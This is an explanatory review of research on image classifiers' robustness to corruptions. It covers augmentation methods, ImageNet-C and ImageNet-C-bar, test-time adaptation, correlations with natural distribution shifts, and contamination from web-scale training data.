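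### Noise patches, painted textures and altered features

Adding Gaussian noise to whole training images improves a network's accuracy on noisy images but usually lowers it on clean ones. Cutout, which blanks out a random square, tends to do the reverse. *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation* (Gontijo Lopes, Yin and colleagues, 2019) combines the two by adding noise only inside a random square. This lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 75.3 to 71.4, while clean accuracy fell from 76.4% to 76.0%. On the larger ResNet-200, mCE fell from 67.5 to 60.4 and clean accuracy did not fall.

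Gaussian noise is one of ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions, and the noisy square can be large enough to cover the whole image. Gontijo Lopes and colleagues therefore recalculated the scores without the three noise corruptions, and ResNet-50's gain shrank from 3.9 points to 2.7. They also tested 12 corruptions without the JPEG compression used in the published files, this time dividing by their own baseline's errors. The gain was 12.8% with noise and 3.1% without it, so most of the benefit on uncompressed images came from the noise corruptions. When Hendrycks and colleagues compared this method with AugMix, they replaced the Gaussian noise with uniform noise to follow the benchmark's rules.

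Stylized-ImageNet redraws every training photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which replaces the textures but keeps the outlines of objects. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) trained a ResNet-50 on these images together with the ordinary photographs and lowered its mCE from 76.7 to 69.3.

DeepAugment, which Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues introduced in 2020, edits a neural network's internal representation of an image instead of the pixels. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (2021), Mintun, Kirillov and Xie measured an average error of 46.6% on ImageNet-C for a ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment, compared with 58.1% for ordinary training. Combining DeepAugment with AugMix lowered the error to 41.0%.

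### Texture and fine detail as causes of brittleness

Geirhos and colleagues created Stylized-ImageNet to test their suspicion that networks recognise objects mainly by texture, such as fur or feathers, while people rely on shape. This could explain why networks fail on corrupted images, since noise and snow easily disrupt texture but leave an object's outline largely intact.

To separate shape from texture, they made 1,280 images in which the two conflicted, such as a cat with an elephant's skin, and showed them to people and networks. Among the answers that matched either cue, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time and ResNet-50 only 22.1%. AlexNet is much less accurate than ResNet-50 but chose the shape more often, 42.9% of the time. Networks can do fairly well on ImageNet without learning shape. A modified ResNet-50 that could only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels still had the correct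 label among its five best guesses for 70.0% of ordinary photographs. The same design scored only 10.0% on the painted images, where texture no longer helps.

The ImageNet-C scores in the paper's appendix do not clearly support the idea that reliance on texture is the main cause of brittleness. If it were, the ResNet-50 trained on painted images alone should have scored best, because it classified images by shape 81% of the time.

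| Training images for ResNet-50 | Clean accuracy | mCE |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 76.1% | 76.7 |
| Painted images only | 60.2% | 77.3 |
| Both together | 74.6% | 69.3 |
| Both, then further training on ordinary photographs | 76.7% | 73.8 |

Training only on painted images gave a slightly worse mCE than ordinary training. The network did better on all three types of noise but much worse on brightness, JPEG compression and two of the blurs. Geirhos and colleagues also found the network weaker on blurred images in a separate test, and suggest that it depends on the sharp edges common in paintings.

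The texture explanation fits the results better if robustness means a small drop in accuracy between clean and corrupted images. The painted-image network's average error on ImageNet-C, calculated from its individual corruption scores, is about 61%, roughly the same as for ordinary training. But its error on clean photographs was already 40%, so corruption added about 21 percentage points, compared with 37 for ordinary training. As with relative mCE, part of that difference may reflect the network's lower clean accuracy. The results support texture as one cause of brittleness, but they can't show that learning shape produced the gain from joint training, since the jointly trained network also saw a greater variety of images.

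Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, looked for an explanation in spatial frequency. The Fourier transform breaks an image into wave patterns, in which low frequencies carry broad changes in light and dark and high frequencies carry fine detail. They removed the low frequencies from ImageNet photographs until people could barely see anything, then trained and tested a network on what was left. Its accuracy still exceeded 50%. Networks can evidently use fine detail that people don't notice, and a corruption that disturbs this detail can make them misclassify images.

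This helps explain why training that improves accuracy on one corruption can reduce it on another. Relative to what a photograph normally contains, Gaussian noise disturbs fine detail much more than fog or reduced contrast does. A network trained on noise learns to ignore fine detail and relies more on the broad patterns that fog and low contrast alter. The accuracies on CIFAR-10-C are consistent with this explanation.

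| Test images | Standard training | Training with Gaussian noise | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3% | 93.7% | 96.9% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 78.3% |
| Impulse noise | 54.3% | 83.1% | 85.6% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 94.6% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 95.3% |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 77.3% | 82.9% | 86.1% |

Training on noisy images raised average accuracy across the corruptions by more than five points but made the network much less accurate on foggy images. Training with AutoAugment, with its brightness and contrast edits removed, raised accuracy on almost every corruption. Yin and colleagues took this as evidence for training on more varied edits. AugMix also follows this approach.

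Yin and colleagues also report an experiment that went against their explanation. They trained a network on random noise with the same average strength as fog at every frequency. The network's accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%, though it should have risen if frequency were all that mattered. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore fine detail but has to use low frequencies, which carry most of a photograph's content. Frequency therefore helps to predict what happens with noise and some blurs, but is a poor guide to fog.

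Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) found in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* that the frequencies to which a network is sensitive depend on its training data, training method and design.

### Adapting to the corruption during the test

Another way to lower the error leaves the training alone and adjusts the network once the corrupted images arrive. It uses batch normalisation, which many image networks apply after each layer. For a signal *z* inside the network, batch normalisation subtracts an average μ and divides by a standard deviation σ:

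$$\hat z=\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}$$

During testing, a network normally uses the μ and σ stored from training. Suppose a signal averaged 2 on clean photographs, with a standard deviation of 1, and fog lowers its average to 1. The next layers then receive values centred on −1 instead of the 0 they were trained on. Recalculating μ from the foggy images centres the values on 0 again, and it requires no labels and no further training of the network's other parameters.

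Schneider, Rusak and colleagues showed in 2020 that recalculating these statistics on corrupted images can significantly lower the error, according to Mintun and colleagues. This suggests that some of the errors come from a shift in the network's internal signals, and that the features it needs to recognise the object are still there.

Adaptation also changes what an ImageNet-C score means. The benchmark is meant to test unfamiliar corruptions, but an adapted network has already seen a batch of unlabeled images with the corruption. Its score therefore measures how well it adjusts to new conditions, and depends on how many images it gets and whether they share the same corruption. A camera on a foggy road may supply hundreds of similar frames within a minute. An online service that receives a blurred photograph followed by a noisy one has no such batch, and statistics calculated from the mixture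 may suit neither image. Scores with and without adaptation are useful for different purposes, so they belong in separate columns.

### Measuring how closely training edits resemble the test

The benchmark's rules rely on the difference between training on a test corruption and training on some other edit. Mintun and colleagues questioned how much that difference matters. In a small experiment, they trained several networks on images made by overlaying edited copies of a photograph, with one type of edit for each network, and tested them on motion blur. None had trained on blur, but the networks trained on geometric edits did much better than the baseline, while those trained on colour edits did not improve. Geometric edits helped because overlaying several slightly shifted copies of a photograph produces an image that looks as if it were taken with a moving camera.

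AugMix makes images this way. Training with it lowered the corruption error for motion blur on ImageNet-C from 84 to 66, one of its largest improvements.

To measure resemblance, Mintun and colleagues needed a distance between edits, and comparing pixels would not do, because two edits can look alike while changing different pixels. They used a network trained in the ordinary way. Its last hidden layer turns an image into a list of numbers, called features, from which the network chooses a label. If *f̂*(*x*) is the list for image *x*, the features of an edit *t* are the average change it causes over a fixed sample of images:

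$$f(t)=\mathbb{E}_{x\in\mathbb{D}_S}\big[\hat f(t(x))-\hat f(x)\big]$$

Two edits are close if they change the features in similar ways. For CIFAR-10, Mintun and colleagues averaged over 100 images.

A training method produces many different edits, so Mintun and colleagues also had to decide how to measure the distance from a whole collection of edits to one corruption. The distance between the two averages predicted error poorly in a simple test. They trained networks on mixtures of impulse noise and motion blur, then tested them on impulse noise. As the share of impulse noise in training fell, the distance between the averages rose steadily, but the error stayed low until the share was almost zero. Networks seem to be able to learn from a few similar examples, even among many dissimilar ones.

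They therefore used the distance from the corruption to the closest edit in a large sample, which they call the minimal sample distance:

$$d_{\text{MSD}}(p_a,p_c)=\min_{a\in\mathbb{A}\sim p_a}\big\|f(a)-\mathbb{E}_{c\sim p_c}[f(c)]\big\|$$

Here *p*ₐ is the training method's distribution of edits, 𝔸 is a sample of 100,000 edits from it, and *p*_c is the distribution of the corruption, whose features are averaged over 100 random versions. In an invented example with two features, the corruption is at (3, 4) and three training edits are at (0, 0), (3, 3) and (−5, 0). The distances are 5, 1 and about 8.9, so the minimal sample distance is 1. The average of the three edits is about 4.7 away, so measuring from the average would make the collection look unhelpful despite its one close match.

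Mintun and colleagues then tested the measure on 512 (2⁹) training schemes, one for every possible subset of nine basic edits from AugMix (five geometric and four for colour). For each scheme, they trained a network, measured its error on CIFAR-10-C and calculated the scheme's distance to each corruption.

For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the schemes fall in the same order whether sorted by distance or by error, and 0 would mean no such relationship. The correlation was 0.90 for impulse noise and 0.86 for motion blur. The exceptions were pixelation (0.35), JPEG compression (0.33) and brightness (0.27). Mintun and colleagues suggest that the features represent brightness badly because it varies so much between photographs.

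Variety alone could partly explain a correlation like this, because a scheme with more types of edit is more likely to include one close to any given corruption and may also make a network more robust for other reasons. But the 512 schemes include every combination of edits, so the effect of each edit can be measured separately. Adding sideways shifts greatly reduced the distance to motion blur but had little effect on the distance to impulse noise. Solarising, which inverts bright areas and can leave scattered bright pixels, greatly reduced the distance to impulse noise but had little effect on the distance to motion blur.

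Another experiment varied how closely the training edits resembled the test corruptions while keeping the type of training the same. Mintun and colleagues sampled 100,000 AugMix edits, sorted them by distance to the test corruptions and trained networks on small selections. About 1,000 random edits were enough to match full AugMix. About 100 of the closest edits were enough to beat it, though by no more than around one percentage point. Networks trained on the most distant edits did about five points worse. Having some similar edits therefore mattered more than having many of them, which is encouraging for methods that try to cover many corruptions at once.

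### ImageNet-C-bar

If a method's success depends on resemblance to the test, its advantage should shrink on corruptions unlike those in ImageNet-C. Mintun and colleagues built a second benchmark, ImageNet-C-bar, to check this.

They began with 30 new corruptions adapted from image filters and noise generators available online, each at ten strengths that kept the picture recognisable to people. Picking the most unusual ones directly would have favoured the most severe damage, which would be expected to raise error anyway. So they assembled 100,000 candidate benchmarks, each with ten corruptions at five strengths, and required an ordinary network's average error on each candidate to be within one percentage point of its error on ImageNet-C. For every corruption in a candidate, they measured the distance to the most similar corruption in ImageNet-C. They ranked the 30 corruptions by how much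 each added to these distances and kept the top ten.

The ten corruptions include checkerboards that hide parts of the picture, concentric waves, several random patterns with different textures, bright sparkles and the distortion of light passing through water. Mintun and colleagues decided how to select them before looking at any results for AugMix or its rivals, so they did not pick corruptions to make those methods fail.

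The table gives average error rates for ResNet-50 on both benchmarks, without JPEG compression of the corrupted images. The last column, calculated from the others, is the share of each method's improvement over the baseline that remained on the new corruptions.

| Training method | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar | Share of improvement kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 58.1% | 57.7% | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 65% |
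| Stylized-ImageNet | 52.4% | 55.8% | 33% |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 60% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 13% |
| DeepAugment | 46.6% | 51.0% | 58% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 55% |

AugMix and Patch Gaussian score almost the same on ImageNet-C, but AugMix leads by more than four points on the new benchmark. Patch Gaussian's improvement falls from 8.8 points on ImageNet-C to 1.1 on the new benchmark. It is the narrowest method in the table, since it adds just one type of noise, and it is close by the distance measure to ImageNet-C's noises and to frosted-glass blur, which scrambles neighbouring pixels.

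Mintun and colleagues tested whether ImageNet-C-bar is harder for any good network, despite the matching. Across five networks that owed their robustness mainly to something other than data augmentation, they found no consistent rise in error. The error of a vision transformer, a newer type of network, fell from 44.5% on ImageNet-C to 41.1% on ImageNet-C-bar. The error of Noisy Student, which also learns from another network's labels for unlabelled images, stayed about the same, at 52.1% and 52.2%. The losses in the table are therefore most likely due to the augmentations' resemblance to ImageNet-C. Stylized-ImageNet is a partial exception, because its painted images look nothing like any of the corruptions. Mintun and colleagues suggest that it helps mainly with damage to fine detail, which is less common in the new benchmark.

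The improvements that remained were real but uneven. AugMix reduced the error on one of the new noises, a pattern of scattered dark pixels, from 68.6% to 43.2%, but made almost no difference on inverse sparkles (76.7% to 76.4%). The dark-pixel noise somewhat resembles impulse noise, and Mintun and colleagues concede that their measure may have overstated its distance from ImageNet-C. Without that noise and the checkerboard, AugMix's error is still about three points below the baseline's (54.3% against 57.4%), but Patch Gaussian (57.2%) and AutoAugment (57.3%) have almost no advantage left.

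A good part of the progress on ImageNet-C came from training on images that resembled the test images, even where researchers had followed the rules. But AugMix and DeepAugment also lowered the error on corruptions chosen to be unlike ImageNet-C's, and memorising ImageNet-C's corruptions cannot explain that improvement. Someone who expects motion blur has good reason to train on images that look like it, while few cameras will ever produce the concentric waves in the new benchmark. That benchmark tests how far a method's benefits extend to other corruptions, but it does not measure performance on real photographs.

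### Holding out types of corruption

Mintun and colleagues propose treating the edits used in training as a training set and the corruptions as a test set. Both sets are then tiny, because ImageNet-C has millions of images but only 15 types of corruption, and several augmentation methods use only about ten basic edits. A researcher should therefore tune a method on one group of corruptions and report the final result on another group that looks different, with both applied to the same photographs.

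ImageNet-C has four extra corruptions for development, but Mintun and colleagues consider them too similar to the 15 in the test. For example, speckle noise is close to shot noise, and Gaussian blur is close to defocus blur. A method tuned on the extra four would in effect be tuned on the test.

Leaving out one corruption at a time has the same weakness, because the network may still train on similar ones. Yin and colleagues trained networks on all the CIFAR-10-C corruptions they could reproduce except one, then tested each network on the one it had missed. Accuracy was higher than with ordinary training in 12 of 13 cases, and on impulse noise it rose from 54.3% to 90.2%. But the network tested on impulse noise had trained on shot and speckle noise. Laugros and colleagues had found that training on any one of three noises protected a network almost fully against the other two, and that four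 types of blur overlapped similarly. Such protection can also fail, as it did with the salt-and-pepper and uniform noises that Geirhos and colleagues tested in 2018. The difference may be due to Laugros and colleagues using fairly mild noise and only five categories. Leaving out a whole family of similar corruptions is still a stricter test than leaving out one member.

Because ImageNet-C-bar has only ten types of corruption, the choice of types also creates more uncertainty than the published margins suggest. Mintun and colleagues report that AugMix's average error on the benchmark varied by about 0.2 points when they repeated the training. Its improvement over the baseline varied far more between corruptions, from a gain of 25 points on the dark-pixel noise to a loss of about one point on brown noise. If the ten types were a random sample of all possible corruptions, the standard error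 of AugMix's 5.3-point average improvement would be about 2.6 points. They are not a random sample, so this estimate is rough, but it suggests that researchers would learn more from adding new types of corruption than from repeating the test on the same ten.

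## Whether corruption scores predict results on real photographs

In everyday use, a classifier must handle blur from real lenses and objects in settings absent from its training photographs. In 2020, two research groups tested whether networks that withstand artificial blur and noise also do better on newly collected images, and reached largely opposite conclusions.

### 204 networks and seven natural shifts

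Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, ran 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 test conditions, which took about a billion predictions. They list 78 standard networks, 86 that used some method meant to improve robustness, such as AugMix, and 30 that had trained on far more data than the usual 1.28 million photographs. (These counts add up to 194, not 204.)

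The conditions include 38 corruptions of 20 kinds. Taori and colleagues used 18 of these kinds in two versions, one from compressed files and one generated in memory, because JPEG compression can change the scores.

They call a distribution shift natural if the test images are unmodified. Their seven natural shifts come from five collections.

| Collection | Images |
|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | New photographs, gathered by repeating ImageNet's original procedure |
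| ObjectNet | Objects in varied positions, against varied backgrounds and from varied angles |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust | Frames from videos |
| YTBB-Robust | Frames from YouTube videos |
| ImageNet-A | Web photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified |

Each video collection provides two shifts. For the first, a network labels one "anchor" frame from each video. For the second, it also labels up to 20 neighbouring frames that look much the same to a person, and a single mistake counts as a failure on that video.

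People had checked the labels in all of these collections. Earlier research had also found that people are about as accurate on ImageNetV2 as on the original test photographs, so unrecognisable photographs can't explain a network's lower accuracy on ImageNetV2.

### Effective and relative robustness

Taori and colleagues give an example of two models. Model A labels 80% of the original photographs correctly and 75% of the new ones, while Model B labels 90% and 76% correctly. B is slightly more accurate on the new photographs, but its accuracy drops by 14 points and A's by only 5, so Taori and colleagues would call A more robust.

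To put a number on this, they need to know how well an ordinary network with the same clean accuracy would do on the new photographs. They estimate it from the standard networks. First they convert each accuracy *p* to its logit, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), a scale on which going from 95% to 96% counts for more than going from 50% to 51%. Then they fit a straight line that predicts a network's logit on the new photographs from its logit on the original ones. Converted back to an accuracy, the prediction for a network with clean accuracy *x* is β(*x*). Effective robustness is the difference between a network's actual accuracy on the new photographs and this prediction:

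$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)\big)$$

Here acc₁ is accuracy on the original test set and acc₂ is accuracy on the new one. Suppose the fitted line lowers every logit by 0.7. Model A's clean logit is ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, which falls to 0.69 and converts back to an expected accuracy of 66.5%. Model B's expected accuracy is 81.7%. A's effective robustness is 75 − 66.5 = 8.5 points, and B's is 76 − 81.7 = −5.7 points.

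A method can also raise effective robustness by making a network worse at everything, as long as its clean accuracy falls by enough. Taori and colleagues therefore add a second measure, relative robustness, which compares a network *f*′ that uses the method with the same network *f* without it:

$$\tau(f')=\mathrm{acc}_2(f')-\mathrm{acc}_2(f)$$

Training on attacked images shows why both effective and relative robustness are needed. On the neighbouring frames of ImageNet-Vid-Robust, ResNet-50s trained this way had an average effective robustness of 4.3 points but an average relative robustness of −8.5 points, so on average they labelled those frames less accurately than the ordinary ResNet-50.

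### What predicted accuracy on the new photographs

For the standard networks, a linear fit on clean accuracy accounted for practically all of the variation in accuracy between networks on ImageNetV2 (*r*² = 1.00), 95% on ObjectNet and on the anchor frames of ImageNet-Vid-Robust, and 83% on the anchor frames of YTBB-Robust. Every standard network was less accurate on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet, by about as much as its clean accuracy predicted.

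ImageNet-A is different because its builders chose photographs that ResNet-50 had misclassified. Networks less accurate than ResNet-50 score close to chance on it, while for more accurate networks each extra point of ImageNet accuracy brings at least eight points on ImageNet-A.

Taori and colleagues then excluded the standard networks. For the remaining networks, they calculated effective robustness on the artificial corruptions and on each natural shift, and measured the linear correlation between the two.

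| Natural shift | Correlation with average over corruptions | Correlation with average over attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.25 | −0.04 |
| ObjectNet | 0.06 | −0.19 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, anchor frames | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| YTBB-Robust, anchor frames | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, neighbouring frames | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| YTBB-Robust, neighbouring frames | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.02 | −0.12 |

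(Elsewhere in the paper, the corruption figures for ImageNetV2 and the ImageNet-Vid-Robust anchor frames are 0.24 and 0.61.)

Taori and colleagues conclude that artificial robustness is at most weakly predictive of natural robustness. This fits the results on ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A but understates the video results, although they do note that the two anchor-frame correlations are statistically significant and worth further study. Video frames often have compression damage and slight motion blur, which may partly explain these correlations, but the correlations alone can't establish that.

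Some individual corruptions were better predictors than the average. The compressed version of the brightness corruption, for example, had a correlation of 0.56 with ImageNetV2. But training a ResNet-50 on images with altered brightness barely helped on ImageNetV2, where its effective robustness was −0.28 points, against −0.36 for the matching baseline. Similarly, training on altered colour saturation cut a network's loss under saturation changes from 12 points to 1, but its loss on video frames only fell from 19 points to 18. Training on a corruption is therefore not enough to give a network whatever makes some networks good at handling both the corruption and real images.

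Even the combination of DeepAugment and AugMix, which did well on ImageNet-C, brought no advantage on ImageNetV2. A ResNet-50 trained with both had an effective robustness of −0.08 points there, meaning its accuracy was almost exactly what would be expected of a standard network with the same ImageNet accuracy.

More training data was the main exception, though an unreliable one. The table gives effective robustness on ImageNetV2.

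| Network | Training data | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet photographs from 11,000 categories | 2.1 points |
| Several ResNeXts | A billion Instagram images | 1.5 points |
| EfficientNet-L2, trained with Noisy Student | 300 million images collected by Google | 1.1 points |
| ResNet-101 | The same 300 million images | −0.23 points |

The last two networks drew on the same collection and ended up on opposite sides of the line, so the number of images can't be the whole explanation. Taori and colleagues suggest that the variety or quality of the labels may matter. When they trained on less data, down to a thirty-second of ImageNet, accuracy fell on both the original and the new photographs, but effective robustness did not change. Even the gains in the table are small. With the extra data, EfficientNet-L2 lost 7.5 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2 instead of the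 expected 8.6.

### Real blur, artwork and shop fronts

Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) tested the link more directly for blur in *The Many Faces of Robustness*. They searched Flickr for ImageNet category names plus the word "blurry" and collected 1,000 photographs from 100 categories. They compared networks' errors on this set, called Real Blurry Images, with the same networks' errors on ImageNet-C's four blur corruptions.

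| Training of ResNet-50 | Clean error | Error on artificial blur | Error on real blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.9% | 65% | 58.7% |
| First trained on about ten times more labelled images | 22.4% | 59% | 54.8% |
| AugMix | 22.5% | 54% | 54.4% |
| DeepAugment | 23.3% | 55% | 54.2% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 24.2% | 45% | 51.7% |

Every method in the table that helped with artificial blur also helped with real blur. The last row is the most persuasive, because that network was slightly less accurate than the standard one on clean photographs, so better general accuracy can't explain its improvement.

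ImageNet-C's blurs predicted fairly well which methods would help on real blur, but they exaggerated how much data augmentation would help. Combining DeepAugment with AugMix reduced error by 20 points on artificial blur and 7 on real blur. AugMix was five points better than extra training data on artificial blur but only 0.4 points better on real blur, a difference too small to be meaningful with 1,000 photographs.

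Hendrycks and colleagues also built ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet categories. Combining the two augmentations lowered ResNet-50's error on ImageNet-R from 63.9% to 53.2%, while its error on ordinary photographs of the same categories rose from 7.9% to 8.0%. Pretraining on ten times more labelled data lowered the ImageNet-R error only to 62.8%.

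The same augmentations helped little on two other datasets. In StreetView StoreFronts, a network classifies photographs of businesses by type, such as bakery or pharmacy. A ResNet-50 trained on North American shop fronts had an error of 27.2% on new ones from the same region and 56.7% on French ones. AugMix lowered the French error only to 55.4%, and DeepAugment raised it to 59.1%. On DeepFashion Remixed, which varies the size, visibility and viewpoint of clothes in photographs, networks that improved under the new conditions had mostly improved by a similar amount under the training conditions.

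Hendrycks and colleagues call the results on ImageNet-R and Real Blurry Images "a resounding validation" of artificial benchmarks. That is too strong, since the shop fronts and the clothes are natural shifts too. Their results do refute a claim they attribute to an early draft by Taori and colleagues, that methods developed on artificial damage cannot help with natural shifts. In the final version, Taori and colleagues claim only that such methods rarely help, and they report an effective robustness of 10.2 points on ImageNet-R for the ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix. So the two groups agree that this network does much better than expected on artwork but no better than expected on ImageNetV2.

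### Choosing corruptions that predict natural shifts

How well a benchmark predicts results on real photographs may also depend on which corruptions it includes. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, measured how much training on each of 40 corruptions helped with each of the others. They used these results to sort the corruptions into six categories. Five roughly correspond to spatial changes, blurs, lighting, fine-grained damage and colour, and the sixth is a mixture.

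They then assembled thousands of small benchmarks at random from these categories. For each benchmark, they took 21 networks and correlated the accuracy each one lost on the benchmark with the accuracy it lost on a natural test set. The table shows the average correlation over five natural test sets: ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and a collection of sketches.

| Benchmark | Average correlation with natural test sets |
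|---|---|
| 6 corruptions from 2 categories | 0.668 |
| 6 corruptions from 3 categories | 0.694 |
| 6 corruptions from 6 categories | 0.716 |
| 12 corruptions from 6 categories | 0.740 |
| 18 corruptions from 6 categories | 0.748 |
| ImageNet-C | 0.702 |
| ImageNet-P | 0.650 |

Six corruptions from six categories predicted results on real photographs slightly better than all 15 in ImageNet-C, which has three similar noises and four blurs. When Laugros and colleagues swapped corruptions so that some categories had many more than others, the average correlation for benchmarks of 12 corruptions fell from 0.740 to as low as 0.680. ImageNetV2 was an exception they could not explain. It had a correlation of 0.857 with ImageNet-C and 0.920 with ImageNet-P, but 0.785 with the balanced sets of 18 corruptions.

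These correlations are far higher than those Taori and colleagues found, but Laugros and colleagues used the plain drop in accuracy, which does not remove the influence of clean accuracy. A generally better network may lose less accuracy on both corrupted images and new photographs, which would produce a correlation even if corruption robustness added no information beyond clean accuracy. Laugros and colleagues write that their 21 networks have comparable clean accuracy, but the networks range from a ResNet-18 to a large ResNeXt trained on Instagram images, which scored 69.8% and 84.2% in Taori and colleagues' tests.

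The differences between benchmarks are also small given that the sample has only 21 networks. If the networks were independent, a correlation of 0.70 would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.4 to 0.9. Laugros and colleagues used the same five natural sets both to work out what makes a good selection and to show that their selections were better. Whether a balanced selection also predicts effective robustness on natural shifts is still unknown.

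### Resemblance as an explanation

Mintun and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile the two papers from 2020. They had found that training on an edit helps with corruptions that a network represents similarly, and they propose that robustness to artificial damage carries over to real damage under the same condition. Taori's and Hendrycks's groups used different natural test sets, and some of these may resemble ImageNet-C more than others.

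This fits several of the results. Real blur looks like artificial blur, and robustness partly carried over to it. French bakeries differ from American ones in their architecture, which no blur or noise filter imitates, and robustness did not carry over. ImageNet-R fits less well, because an embroidered goldfish doesn't look much like a photograph with noise or fog. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that both artwork and varied augmentation change an object's texture. If that is the explanation, the ImageNet-R result depends on how closely its images resemble the augmented training images, not on how closely they resemble ImageNet-C.

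Mintun and colleagues did not test the idea on real damage, and their method can't easily be applied to it. Their minimal sample distance relies on comparing a network's features for the same picture before and after an edit, but a blurry photograph from Flickr has no sharp original. Without a separate measure of similarity, researchers could reason in a circle by counting two kinds of damage as similar because robustness carried over between them.

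Later evidence from driving scenes shows that a person's judgement of resemblance is a poor substitute. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested models that label every pixel of a street scene with a category such as road or pedestrian. They compared the models' scores on street photographs altered by ImageNet-C's corruptions, at severity 3, to their scores on photographs of similar places taken in real snow, fog, rain and darkness.

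| Artificial corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Artificial snow looks to a person quite different from real snow, but it was the best predictor in the table. Artificial frost predicted results in real fog much better than artificial fog did. These pairings may still fit Mintun and colleagues' explanation, since it concerns similarity in a network's features, which Agnihotri and colleagues did not measure.

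Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the average of 0.759 that artificial corruptions are a reliable stand-in for real ones when comparing models. But they did not adjust for the models' scores in good weather, so part of that figure may only show that stronger models score higher in all conditions. The difference between the snow and fog correlations is more informative, because both come from the same models. A model's score on artificial fog could badly mislead someone choosing a model for a foggy road.

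### Isolating a cause and sampling real variation

Each damaged image in a corruption test differs from its original only in the added damage, so that damage must cause any change in a classifier's accuracy. However, the damage is simulated in software and only imitates what occurs in real photographs.

ImageNetV2 contains real photographs with real variation, but they differ from ImageNet's in many ways at once, and they have no matching ImageNet originals to compare them with. Hendrycks and colleagues report that networks lose 11 to 14% of their accuracy on it, and that other researchers later traced much of this loss to a statistical bias in how its builders selected the photographs. Correcting for the bias left an estimated loss of 3.6%. A natural test set can therefore show that accuracy falls on one collection of photographs without showing why, and the result may not hold for another.

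StreetView StoreFronts controls for some differences by changing one recorded attribute at a time. An older camera raised the standard network's error only from 27.2% to 28.6%, so equipment had little to do with the near doubling of error in France. But changing the region to France still changes architecture, signs and everything else that differs between the two regions.

*Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) introduces ImageNet-ES, which contains 202,000 images made from 2,000 originals. The researchers displayed the originals on a monitor and photographed them with the lights on and off. According to *Measurement Plasticity* (2025), they used automatic exposure as well as all 27 combinations of three sensor sensitivities, three shutter speeds and three apertures. Two captures can therefore differ in shutter speed alone, as in a corruption test, but the damage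 comes from a real lens and sensor. Each capture also has a known original, which Mintun and colleagues' distance measure would need.

The ImageNet-ES paper found that existing augmentations did not cover these changes. Adding the camera's variations to the training images improved robustness, even on conventional benchmarks. A photograph of a monitor still differs from one of an ordinary scene because the screen gives off its own light. A follow-up set, ImageNet-ES-Diverse, instead uses printed pictures under six kinds of lighting.

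## Web-scale training and the loss of unseen corruptions, 2021 to 2026

A score on ImageNet-C measures how well a network handles unfamiliar corruptions only if its training images were free of them. ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs largely met this condition, although they also came from the web and some are blurry. The condition no longer held when developers began training on web collections hundreds of times larger. CLIP, a network that OpenAI introduced in 2021, learned to match 400 million web images with their captions. It can sort photographs into ImageNet's categories without further training by comparing each one with phrases such as "a photo of a beagle".

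In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images, for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related terms. They easily found examples from all four corruption families. Hendrycks and Dietterich had asked researchers to state whether they trained on the test corruptions, but developers who have never looked at most of their training images can't give a precise answer.

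Meanwhile, scores on ImageNet-C improved greatly. *Accessing Vision Foundation Models via ImageNet-1K* (2024) gives error scores of 54.3, 42.8 and 31.4 for the small, base and large versions of DINOv2, a family of networks trained on 142 million images. Whether these are mCEs or plain error rates, the large version does far better than an ordinary ResNet-50, which has an mCE of 76.7 and an average error of about 61%. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that the next generation of the family is the most robust to ImageNet-C among the models it compares.

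A network can also benefit from web images that it never saw. In the 2024 paper, new networks trained on ImageNet alone learned to reproduce the outputs of a larger DINOv2 network. They scored slightly better on ImageNet-C than the DINOv2 networks of the same size (50.5, 38.6 and 29.9). A list of a network's own training images therefore cannot rule out exposure.

### Two explanations for a high score

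A high score on ImageNet-C has two possible explanations when a network was trained on web images. The network may recognise a beagle through motion blur because it relies on features that survive many kinds of corruption, in which case it should also do fairly well on corruptions that nobody has tried yet. Alternatively, its training images may have included thousands of blurred dogs, and the score is then little evidence of how it would handle other corruptions. Only the first explanation was possible for networks trained on clean photographs.

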